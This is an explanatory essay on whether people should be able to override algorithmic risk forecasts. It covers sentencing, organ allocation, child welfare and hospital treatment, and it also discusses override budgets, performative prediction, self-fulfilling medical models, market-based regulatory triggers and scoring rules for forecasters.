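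Solove and Matsumi make a broader version of this argument in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. A model can predict whether an offender will commit another crime, but it can't determine how much that should affect the sentence. Someone who cares mainly about public safety will give the forecast far more weight than someone who believes that punishment should fit the crime. They worry that a score draws attention to its accuracy and away from the question of how much weight it should get. They also point out that lawyers have argued since antiquity about whether to apply rules strictly or make exceptions out of compassion, and adopting a formula without overrides means choosing strictness.

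Supporters of overrides even see some value in inconsistency, because prejudice does less harm when it varies between officials. But a bias is much easier to find and remove in one written formula than in a hundred officials.

Institutions can write some of their other aims into a binding rule, as supporters of binding forecasts might suggest. The liver scheme does this to some extent by sending about one liver in ten, chosen at random, to a separate group that includes patients whose main problem is itching. But other aims are hard to write down. PSC Support agrees with the review that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. Institutions tend to drop aims like these when they have to turn a decision into a calculation. Surgeons deciding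 case by case could take drinking into account without anyone setting a number, but patients would then depend on how strongly their own surgeon disapproved of alcohol.

Another argument is that if an institution is going to jail someone or refuse her a liver, it owes her a decision by somebody who can listen to her reasons, answer them and change the outcome. Part of the argument is practical, because a hearing can reveal unusual facts that the forecast missed. But many people would want a hearing even if it made decisions no more accurate, since under a binding forecast nothing they say can make a difference. Solove and Matsumi touch on this briefly when they include due process, empathy and listening among the qualities of good decision-making.

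The *Financial Times* investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that a score would decide her place in the queue. When she asked the NHS to explain it, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. A clear explanation and an appeal would have answered much of her complaint without letting every surgeon override the score. In the US, a transplant programme can ask a national board for a different score if it believes the calculated one misstates a patient's urgency, according to OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*. A hearing about a scarce organ is also awkward because the people who would lose it are not there to give their own reasons.

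Solove and Matsumi wrote in 2024 that machines could not take account of emotion, morality or value judgments. Language models can now read a plea for mercy and write a reasoned reply, so the argument for human judgment depends more on who has the authority to grant mercy and who is accountable for the decision.

Solove and Matsumi also cite evidence against relying on overrides. In the research they cite, people deferred to automated systems, missed the systems' errors and often made the results less accurate when they departed from the advice. In one experiment, warnings about the limits of a criminal risk score had no significant effect on people's decisions. Solove and Matsumi are sceptical of combining people and algorithms at all, so their arguments support keeping forecasts out of some decisions at least as much as they support letting a judge see the forecast and overrule it.

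An institution can't judge a merciful override by its outcome, because a judge who releases a father for his children's sake may expect him to miss his court date. It can at least check whether officials treat people in similar positions alike. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced the score. They also found no clear relationship between neighbourhood poverty and investigation rates for cases that should have had the mandatory label. They cite a less reassuring result from the courts, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

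## The case for limited discretion between the two

If people override good forecasts too often but some forecasts badly need overriding, an institution might do best to allow overrides but limit their number or size, or require staff to take certain steps first. Supporters of this approach think that calling a forecast "advisory" protects nobody unless someone has designed and tested the process for using it in decisions.

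### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green doubts that any of these approaches works. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign each one. Officials with real discretion often follow bad advice and reject good advice, and US judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants. Policies that call for meaningful oversight are usually meant to ensure that officials understand the algorithm, but in some experiments explanations led people to trust its advice more even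 when it was wrong.

Part of the difficulty of overseeing a model comes from the task itself. An agency adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green argues that spotting those mistakes is harder than making the prediction.

He also thinks that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable. If an agency doesn't trust a model to decide alone, adding a person who can't reliably correct it reassures the public without fixing the problem. That person can then be blamed for the model's errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns against scapegoating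 people for failures that are often outside their control.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, the agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it, including experiments on how people use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it. A trustworthy algorithm could make decisions largely on its own if they need little discretion, while an untrustworthy one would be excluded from decisions that need a lot of discretion. In all other cases, officials would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

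The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County complicates this argument because staff there overrode many of the algorithm's errors, as Green acknowledges. Those errors came from a fault in live database queries, so a review before adoption could easily have missed it. Green wants agencies to keep monitoring their algorithms after adoption, but monitoring tends to reveal a pattern after many cases, while a hotline worker can correct an error in the case she is handling.

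Green's default also favours unaided human judgment when evidence is lacking, although the New York bail study suggests that unaided judges make many avoidable mistakes. He answers that rejecting an algorithm doesn't oblige an agency to leave everything else as it is. A position paper, *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, says that current oversight rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgment but still calls it a necessary safeguard. Much of the evidence against overrides concerns people who could depart from the forecast as often and as far as they liked, so it doesn't show how well they would do under tighter limits.

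### Rationing overrides

One such limit is a fixed number of overrides. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how a caseworker should spend them. In their model, two households arrive in each period and there is a place for only one. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and a caseworker who sees this may override the rule, but only K times in T periods. She should do so only when the extra benefit is at least as large as a threshold:

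threshold = expected future gains with all her remaining overrides − expected future gains with one fewer

The threshold is the price of using an override now, because it measures what the same override would be worth later.

Suppose the caseworker has one override to use on either Monday or Tuesday. On half of all days the default is right, on a quarter an override would add 2 months of stable housing, and on a quarter it would add 10. On Tuesday she would use a leftover override for any gain, since it would otherwise expire. Saving it for Tuesday is therefore worth ½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 10 = 3 months on average, so on Monday she should override for a gain of 10 months but not for a gain of 2. This policy adds ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 3 = 4.75 months on average, compared with 4.5 if she overrides at the first opportunity.

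The threshold is higher when more days remain and lower when she has more overrides left. With three days and one override, it starts at 4.75 months. With three days and two overrides, it starts at 1.25 months, so she should accept a gain of 2 months on the first day.

It makes sense to save an override more often when very large gains are possible but rare. Suppose an override would add one month on 45% of days and 51 months on 5%, perhaps because it gets a family out of danger. The average gain is still 3 months, so the threshold in the two-day case is still 3, but the caseworker now saves her override on 95% of Mondays instead of 75%. Using this threshold adds 5.4 months on average, compared with 4.5 for overriding at the first opportunity.

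High stakes alone are not a reason to save an override for later. If every gain in the example doubled, the threshold would double too, and the caseworker would override on the same days. Pokharel and colleagues proved this for a broad class of distributions, in which only the distribution's shape affects how often she should override. When households' benefits follow an exponential distribution, where large values are uncommon and rarely extreme, she saves the override on about 70% of first days. In the most lopsided example they tried, she saves it more than 99% of the time.

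Pokharel and colleagues used data from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no formula to override, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree to reproduce their usual choices from 34 facts about each household. They counted any departure from the tree's prediction as an override.

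Overrides varied with the supply of places. Caseworkers were less likely to choose a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing if more places had recently opened, with odds 19% lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. Caseworkers also overrode more on Mondays, when the odds were 24% higher than on other weekdays, and more in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in November or December. In the model, people use overrides early when the possible gains are fairly even.

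Pokharel and colleagues say that their data can't confirm this explanation. They couldn't observe how much any household gained. Staffing and intake schedules might produce the Monday pattern, since households that wait out the weekend may arrive in worse shape. Nobody recorded the caseworkers' actual routine, so some of the "overrides" may be the tree's mistakes. The response to vacancies also fits the simpler idea that discretion depends on what is available. The study didn't test a formal budget, so it can't show whether one would improve decisions.

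A budget of overrides can also run out before a case that warrants one. In the first example, the caseworker is right to use her override on Monday for a gain of 10 months, but one time in four an override on Tuesday would have added another 10. Tuesday's household then loses out because of who came the day before, and binding rules should prevent that sort of arbitrariness.

Small override budgets are more likely to run out by chance. If 5% of probation cases deserve an override, and each officer has 20 cases and two overrides, about one officer in 13 will have more deserving cases than overrides. Ten officers who share 20 overrides across 200 cases will almost never have that problem, but one careless officer can use up her colleagues' share. A soft cap, like the one in Minnesota's draft policy, prevents these shortages because staff can exceed it. A hard limit is difficult to defend for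 decisions about jail or a child's safety, because an official who has run out of overrides may have to make a decision she knows is wrong.

### Small adjustments

Other designs limit how far people can adjust a forecast. They came out of research on people who ignore good forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) describe their earlier experiments, in which people who had seen a model make mistakes became much more likely to choose a human's forecasts over the model's. Many did so even after seeing the model outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Most participants who knew nothing about the model's performance chose to use it, so the aversion isn't a general dislike of algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) even found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment.

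Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict how 20 real students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts, in effect an override budget.

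The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a larger online experiment, 71% chose the model when they could move its forecasts by 10 points and 68% when they could move them by only 2, compared with 47% when they could not change them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found that allowing adjustments had a similar effect with forecasts of bicycle rentals. About 74% of participants chose a model they could adjust and 51% chose one they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference.

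Narrow limits also kept people from making the forecasts less accurate. In the final experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 points were off by 17.9 points on average, about the same as those who used them unchanged. Participants who adjusted them freely were off by just over 20, and those who relied on their own judgment by 24.5. Participants partly chose their own method, which could distort this comparison, but the group randomly offered limited adjustment also did better than the group offered free adjustment.

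These participants were given the same nine facts about each student as the model, so they had no information of their own to add. Allowing limited adjustments helped because it made them more willing to use the model. An institution that already requires its staff to start from the forecast would gain much less from allowing adjustments.

A narrow band also makes poor use of private information. Suppose doctors at the hospital that treats patients above 25% risk may move a forecast by up to five percentage points. A doctor can then withhold treatment from a patient forecast at 28%, but not from the patients forecast at 40% whose true risk is 20%, even though she sees them walking about. She can change the decision in borderline cases, where a mistake in either direction does little harm, but not when the model is badly wrong. An override budget would let her make a few corrections of any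 size.

### Showing the forecast only when it is likely to help

People who see a forecast every time may come to imitate it or stop paying attention. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested a system that advises people only when its advice is likely to help. They recruited 1,096 people online, who each estimated the risk that each of 50 real defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. In the groups that received advice, participants first made their own estimate. One group then always saw a model's estimate. Another saw it only when a separate program, trained on earlier human estimates, predicted that the model would be more accurate than the participant, which happened in 37% of cases.

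Noti and Chen scored each prediction as one minus the squared error, so higher scores are better. People without advice averaged 0.719, those who always saw it 0.770, and those who saw it selectively 0.781. The model alone did better, at about 0.80, although the selective group beat it on a score based on the unsquared error. When selective advice differed from their own estimate, participants switched to the exact value advised 74% of the time, compared with 31% for those who always saw advice. Rarity seems to be part of the reason, because among people who received advice at random times, those who got less of it followed it more.

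Selective advice also preserved people's useful tendency to predict zero risk in some cases. Participants without advice did this about a tenth of the time and were unusually accurate when they did. The model never predicted zero, and participants who always saw its estimates almost stopped predicting it, but those who received selective advice continued to.

A court might still prefer to show the forecast every time. If any estimate above 30% counted as high risk, the selective group would miss 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, against 42% in the group that always saw the forecast. The selective group would, however, wrongly flag fewer of those who kept to their terms, 23% against 38%. Judges may not respond like online volunteers, and a defendant's lawyer could reasonably object if the court withheld a favourable forecast from the judge. Judges might also take the absence of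 a forecast as approval of their first guess, even though Noti and Chen found that the program was right about whether to show one only 74% of the time.

### Reasons, reviewers and track records

Many institutions make staff justify an override or get it approved, as in Minnesota's draft policy and on the Allegheny County hotline. Having to give reasons may make an official reconsider relying on a weak clue, such as a man looking tired, and it gives the model's maintainers a record of what the model misses. Green lists written reasons and supervisors' approval among the measures that agencies use but researchers still need to evaluate.

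Reasons for overriding a forecast can become boilerplate. "Flight risk", which was enough for judges in Kentucky, would fit almost any defendant. A form is more useful if it requires a fact that the model lacks and someone else could check, such as that a patient walked to the bathroom unaided this morning.

If officials must give reasons only when they disagree with a forecast, a tired official who doubts it may accept it to avoid the paperwork. The requirement can therefore discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. An institution could reduce this effect by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where officials agreed. It could also have officials record their own judgment before they see the forecast, which Green says can improve results.

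A second reviewer is useful if she can check the facts herself and has nothing to gain from the answer. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and argues for designing their roles to account for these risks. A supervisor with a target for agreement with the algorithm, like the one former NaviHealth case managers described, would be a poor judge of whether to depart from the algorithm's forecast.

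An institution could instead give more freedom to people whose past overrides have turned out well. This is worthwhile only if staff differ widely in skill, and identifying the better ones takes many cases. Suppose the hospital reviews each doctor after she has overridden the protocol to withhold treatment from 20 patients, and lets her continue if no more than five had clots. An observant doctor who picks patients with a true risk of 20% would lose the right to override about one time in five. A doctor who picks at random from patients with a 40% risk would keep it about one time in eight.

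Because of selective labels, the hospital can run this test only on overrides that withhold treatment, and a court can run it only on overrides that release someone. A judge who wanted to protect her record could therefore override the rule only to detain people, since nobody can prove those decisions wrong. Departing from the rule at random in a few cases would supply some of the missing evidence, but a court would find it hard to justify choosing at random who goes to jail.

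## Whether a forecast still means the same thing once it triggers action

Hospitals forecast harm so they can prevent it. When a forecast leads to successful treatment, the outcome no longer matches the forecast. The examples so far have mostly left this out by treating a patient's risk as fixed, so that a forecast is either right or wrong about it.

Suppose the hospital adopts a milder treatment that halves a patient's risk of blood clots. Its side effects and costs are together an eighth as bad as a clot, so it is worth giving to anyone whose untreated risk is above 25%, the same threshold as before. The hospital's model, trained on records of untreated patients, forecasts a 40% risk for each of 100 new patients. Under a binding rule, doctors treat all 100, and 20 of the patients have clots.

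If a model correctly forecasts 40 clots without treatment, and treatment then prevents 20 of them, an auditor who compares the forecast with the outcome will wrongly conclude that the model overstates the risk by a factor of two.

Suppose the hospital believes the auditor and retrains the model on this year's records. The new model forecasts 20%, so the rule recommends no treatment, and next year 40 of the 100 patients have clots. Retraining on those records brings the forecast back to 40%, and treatment resumes. The hospital ends up treating everyone one year and no one the next, although the patients' risk without treatment and the treatment's effect stay the same.

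Suppose instead that the forecast is advisory and doctors treat a random half of 100 patients. Ten of the 50 treated patients and 20 of the 50 untreated patients have clots, or 30% overall. A model retrained on these records forecasts 30%, so the hospital still recommends treatment, but only because its doctors ignored the advice so often. If they had treated 80 of the patients, 24% of all patients would have had clots, and the hospital would have used the retrained model's forecast to recommend against treatment.

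The same label, "risk of a clot", could appear on the doctor's screen in each case, but the numbers are forecasts of different things:

| Forecast | Who received treatment in the records | What the number forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nobody | Risk without treatment |
| 20% | Everybody | Risk with treatment |
| 30% | A random half | Risk for a patient with an even chance of treatment |

The 25% threshold applies to the risk without treatment, so the rule should use only the 40% figure. The 30% figure doesn't describe any patient's risk once her doctor has decided what to do.

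### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard mathematical form. A forecast is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The clot forecast is self-defeating, because acting on it makes the clot less likely. A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If a bank charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it predicts that she may default, the higher payments make default more likely.

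Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues instead give each model θ its own distribution D(θ), the people and outcomes that appear when an institution uses that model. The institution retrains by finding the model that best fits D(θ), using it, and then fitting another model to the resulting data. The process stops if it reaches a performatively stable model, which is one that already best fits the data its own use produces.

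The hospital never reaches a stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable model if the measure of error is suitably curved and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. A sharp cutoff violates the second condition, because doctors go from treating nobody to treating everybody when the forecast rises from 24% to 26%.

Suppose instead that doctors respond gradually, treating nobody at a forecast of 0%, half the patients at 20% and all of them at 40%. Starting from 40%, repeated retraining moves the forecast to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and it eventually settles near 26.7%. Doctors then treat two-thirds of the patients, and 26.7% of patients have clots, as forecast. The forecast is stable and accurate, but a third of the patients go untreated even though all of them would be better off with treatment. Under the original model's forecast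 of 40%, doctors would have treated everyone.

Later work has made stability easier to reach. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms will converge to it. That is useful if the aim is to stop repeatedly retraining a model as its forecasts change the data, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining converges to the model with the largest possible error on the data that model produces.

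Minimising a forecast's average error can be a poor aim when the forecast affects the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would repay at a bank's standard interest rate. The bank charges less when it expects more of them to repay, and each percentage point in its forecast above 50% raises the repayment rate by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75% then comes exactly true. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though only about 77% repay. The higher forecast makes loans cheaper and repayment more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the overestimate adds.

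For a group in which only 30% would repay at the standard rate, the bank's error is lowest when it forecasts 17%. That forecast leads to higher interest rates, which lower repayment to about 23%. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to make predictions accurate, learning patterns in the population and steering the population toward more predictable outcomes. A bank that rewards its analysts only for accuracy gives them a reason to steer, which would leave these borrowers with higher interest rates and more defaults.

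### When no forecast can be right

Under the hospital's binding rule, any forecast above 25% leads to treatment and a clot rate of 20%. Any forecast of 25% or less leads to no treatment and a clot rate of 40%. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the patients and the treatment could not give a forecast that matched the resulting clot rate.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, define a correct forecast as one that matches the outcomes that follow once it is made. They give a Covid-19 example in which no forecast can be correct. If a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, and distancing always works, a high forecast leads to few infections and a low one leads to many.

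A forecast can keep its meaning if the forecaster states the risk under each possible action. "40% if untreated, 20% if treated" is correct whatever the hospital decides. Climate scientists make the same kind of conditional forecast when they project global temperature for different levels of pollution. Since the burdens of treatment are an eighth as bad as a clot, doctors should treat when the gap between the two numbers is more than 12.5 percentage points. With both numbers, they no longer have to assume that treatment halves everybody's risk.

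Naming the action a forecast assumes, as in "risk if treated", isn't always enough to keep the forecast correct. Boeken and colleagues proved that, when we know only which factors can influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed exactly when the stated conditions cut every connection between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a patient hears that her risk of a clot is 40% and starts walking around the ward, which prevents clots. The forecast then affects her risk by a route other than treatment, so "if treated" doesn't fully specify the situation. A connection can also remain if doctors choose whom to treat using signs of risk missing from the records.

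Another way to avoid this problem is to forecast over a period too short for anyone's response to affect the outcome, as some researchers did with Covid-19 cases. This is little help to a hospital, which needs the forecast early enough to prevent the clot.

Selective labels remain a problem, because a rule that treats everyone at 40% leaves no untreated cases at that level to check the "if untreated" half of the forecast against. This also makes it hard to pay a forecaster for getting that half right.

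### Accurate models that harm patients

A policy can harm patients while the model behind it appears to work better than before. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to forecast who will survive for six months and reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the people it helped.

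Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Under the old policy of giving everyone radiotherapy, 60 patients in the first group and 40 in the second survived for six months. Radiotherapy did nothing for the slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20 patients with fast-growing tumours survive. The new policy of withholding it from them therefore causes 20 early deaths. Yet the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' chances of survival are now further apart.

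A good policy can lower a model's AUC. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with a 40% risk of a clot and 100 with a 10% risk, and it starts treating the riskier group. Clots fall from 50 to 30, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. Managers who kept only the tools whose AUC rose would keep the radiotherapy policy and abandon the clot policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results for models already in use, such as the widely used sepsis model, may be partly due to successful prevention.

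Calibration has the same weakness. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treated the same patients as before, or they changed treatment only where the change had no effect. A hospital that requires a model of untreated risk to stay calibrated is in effect ruling out any model that changes outcomes.

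These proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and that the model sorts patients into just two groups. The researchers used simulations and no patient data, so they can't say how often real models cause this kind of harm. But the simulations produced harmful cases with ordinary treatment effects, including some in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The researchers recommend giving the model to a random selection of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. They say American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI still focuses on predictive performance.

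Self-fulfilling forecasts also stop hospitals from learning that circumstances have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a form of machine life support, to anyone with a forecast chance of survival below 10%. Improvements in the machines might later give some of these patients a much better chance, but the hospital would not find out, because it would never put them on ECMO. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, even when a patient would have died anyway, doctors can't tell whether the forecast was right or whether acting on it caused her death.

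*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. A hospital has such patients only if its doctors can override the forecast, which is a good reason to allow some overrides even when the model is better than the doctors.

### Market prices as triggers

Financial regulators run into the same problem when they rely on market prices. A share price is partly a forecast, since it depends on what traders expect a company to be worth. Many economists have therefore urged bank supervisors to watch prices and step in when they fall. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott showed in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2009) how the prospect of intervention can remove the information the supervisor wants.

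Suppose a bank's condition is a number known to traders but not to the regulator, and its shares are worth that number in dollars. Help from the regulator adds $20. Because helping is costly, the regulator wants to help only banks whose condition is below 50. If traders expect it to do so, the shares of a bank at 40 trade at $60 because the price includes the expected help. The shares of a bank at 60 trade at the same price without help, so the regulator can't tell from the price which bank is in trouble.

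A simple binding trigger makes things worse. Suppose a regulator promises to help only banks whose shares trade below $50, and one bank's shares are worth $40 without help and $60 with it. If traders expect help, the shares trade at $60 and the regulator does nothing. If they expect no help, the shares trade at $40 and the regulator steps in. No price is consistent with what the regulator does next, just as no single clot forecast could be correct at the hospital.

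The regulator can solve the problem with its own information. If its examiners can estimate each bank's condition to within less than 10 points, half the value of the help, they can tell a bank at 40 from one at 60, and the price then supplies the exact figure. If their estimates are less accurate, the regulator can't reliably carry out its preferred policy. If the estimates are inaccurate enough, the model has no equilibrium, meaning no set of prices fits both the banks' condition and the regulator's response. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading. So market prices can add to bank examinations but can't replace them, even though the model assumes traders know everything about the banks.

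The ambiguity arises only when intervention raises the price. If the regulator instead protects depositors by forcing a weak bank to sell its assets cheaply, the bank's shares become worth even less, and a low price remains a clear sign of trouble.

A more gradual binding rule can also make prices informative. Suppose the regulator commits to a chance of help that falls steadily from 100% at a share price of $50 to zero at $70. The bank at 40 now trades at $55 and the bank at 60 trades at $65, so each price corresponds to one condition. But the regulator must leave the weaker bank without help a quarter of the time and help the stronger one a quarter of the time. Bond and colleagues proved that every binding rule based only on the price must depart from the regulator's preferred policy over a range of conditions at least as wide as the value of the help, which is 20 points here.

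They also suggest a second market, in a security that pays $1 if the regulator intervenes. Its price shows whether the share price already includes the benefit of an expected intervention. If a bank's shares trade at $60 and this security trades near $1, traders expect the regulator to intervene, and the shares would be worth $40 otherwise; if the security trades near zero, the shares are worth $60 without intervention. This works no matter how poor the examiners' work is, but only if everyone can verify whether the regulator intervened.

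There is some evidence that real prices behave as the model predicts. Bond and colleagues cite research showing that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after unexpectedly bad examination results, presumably because investors expected the regulator to act. Other studies found that the price of banks' debt was only weakly linked to the banks' risk when government support was more likely. In a related draft, *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue that intervention can also give speculators less reason to trade on what they know, so prices reflect less of their information.

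Central banks face a similar problem if they respond to other people's inflation forecasts. Suppose a central bank with a 2% target raises interest rates only when private forecasters predict inflation above 2%, and a jump in oil prices will push inflation to 4% unless the bank acts. If forecasters trust the bank to hit its target and predict 2%, the bank does nothing and inflation reaches 4%, so their forecast is wrong. If they predict 4%, the bank acts and inflation stays at 2%, so that forecast is wrong too.

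In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) analysed a fuller model of the economy and found that when a central bank strictly targets private forecasts, there is typically no equilibrium in which forecasters correctly anticipate what will happen. They concluded that private forecasts can be useful but a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

In *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, the economist Bill Woolsey (2011) objects that Bernanke and Woodford treat forecasters as if they all knew the true model, when in reality nobody does and a central bank can learn from their disagreements. This is a fair objection to relying only on the bank's own staff. But the more forecasters trust the bank to hit its 2% inflation target, the less it can learn about anything else from their inflation forecasts. Woolsey also describes a more promising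 idea from Bernanke and Woodford's paper: the bank could put private forecasts of the underlying shocks into its own model. In their example, it would ask forecasters about oil prices, which its interest rates affect much less than they affect inflation.

### Whether a binding rule destroys the forecast's meaning

A forecast can keep its meaning once a rule turns it into action, if it is conditional on a stated treatment decision. Under the hospital's rule, a bare "risk of a clot" is meaningless because no value would be correct, but "40% without treatment" means the same thing under every rule. If the rule is public, a reader can also work out that doctors will treat the patient and that her risk will therefore be 20%.

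Unpredictable overrides make a forecast harder to interpret. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients and give their doctors the same advice, but doctors treat a random half of the patients at one and a random 90% at the other. The clot rates will be 30% and 22%. If both hospitals retrain their models without recording who received treatment, their forecasts for the same patient will fall on opposite sides of the 25% threshold.

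Even recording each treatment may not be enough, because the records may leave out why doctors chose it. In an earlier example, a doctor noticed that 20 of her 100 patients were walking about. Without treatment, the risk of a clot was 20% for those patients and 45% for the other 80. Suppose she treats only the 80 and halves their risk. Eighteen of them (22.5%) get clots, compared with four of the 20 untreated patients (20%). An analyst who doesn't know about the walking could conclude that the treatment causes clots, even though the doctor made the right decision for both groups.

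A binding rule avoids this problem because doctors' private impressions play no part in who receives treatment. The hospital can also test the model near the threshold, even though it has no untreated patients at 40%. Patients at 24% go untreated and should have clots about 24% of the time, while patients at 26% are treated and should have clots about 13% of the time. If the clot rate falls by roughly half at the threshold, the forecasts and the assumed effect of treatment are probably right for patients near it, though patients at 40% might respond differently.

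Central banks already publish forecasts that depend on their own decisions. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* describes how banks such as the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank publicly discuss projections based on how they intend to set interest rates. A forecast of 2% inflation then means that inflation will be 2% if the bank carries out its plan. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) treats this conditionality as one of the main issues raised by a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting. If the bank changes its plan and inflation comes out at 3%, the forecast may still have been right about the original plan.

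Courts could label their risk scores in the same way. A score based on past defendants forecasts how people behave under the reminders and supervision those defendants received. A judge who releases someone without any of that support is relying on a forecast for different circumstances, even if the court has never changed its model.

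## Whether forecasters still gain from telling the truth

A hospital that asks for forecasts of a patient's clot risk with and without treatment can check only one of them, because it either treats her or doesn't. The forecaster, whether a consultant, a software company or a trader in a market, can be wrong about the other without anyone finding out. If the hospital also bases its decision on the forecasts, the forecaster can influence which one it checks.

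### Paying for accuracy

The Brier score is a common way to assess forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 40% gets a penalty of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 if the event happens and 0.4² = 0.16 if it doesn't.

Suppose she believes the chance is 40%. If she reports 40%, her expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25, and reporting 20% would raise it to 0.28. In general, if she believes *p* and reports *r*:

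expected penalty = (p − r)² + p(1 − p)

The squared term is zero only when she reports what she believes, so any lie raises her expected penalty. A payment with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule. Some natural-looking payments lack it. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome rather than the square of that gap, her expected penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 40% and 0.40 for reporting 0%, so she would do best to report 0%. A flat fee gives her no reason to lie or to be accurate.

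Even an honest forecaster can't avoid the other part of the penalty, p(1 − p). It is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. This does no harm as long as she can't influence which event she forecasts.

### When the forecast picks the action

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 what happens when the forecaster can influence the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells their example. A company can take action A, which has a 50% chance of success, or action B, which has a 25% chance. It asks a forecaster for both probabilities and takes the action with the higher one. Afterwards it pays her 1 plus the base-ten logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, which is another strictly proper scoring rule.

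If she is honest, the company takes A and her expected score is 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70. If she instead reports 20% for A and leaves B at 25%, the company takes B and her expected score rises to 1 + 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75, or about 0.76. Nobody tests her lie about A, and her forecast for B is exactly right, so an auditor who checked her record would find nothing wrong. The Brier score creates the same incentive. Boeken and colleagues calculate that steering the company to B cuts her expected penalty from 0.25 to about 0.19.

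*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives a starker example, in which the best action has ten equally likely results and another action always leads to the same bad result. Under a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest forecaster earns 0.1 if the company takes the best action and 1 if it takes the other.

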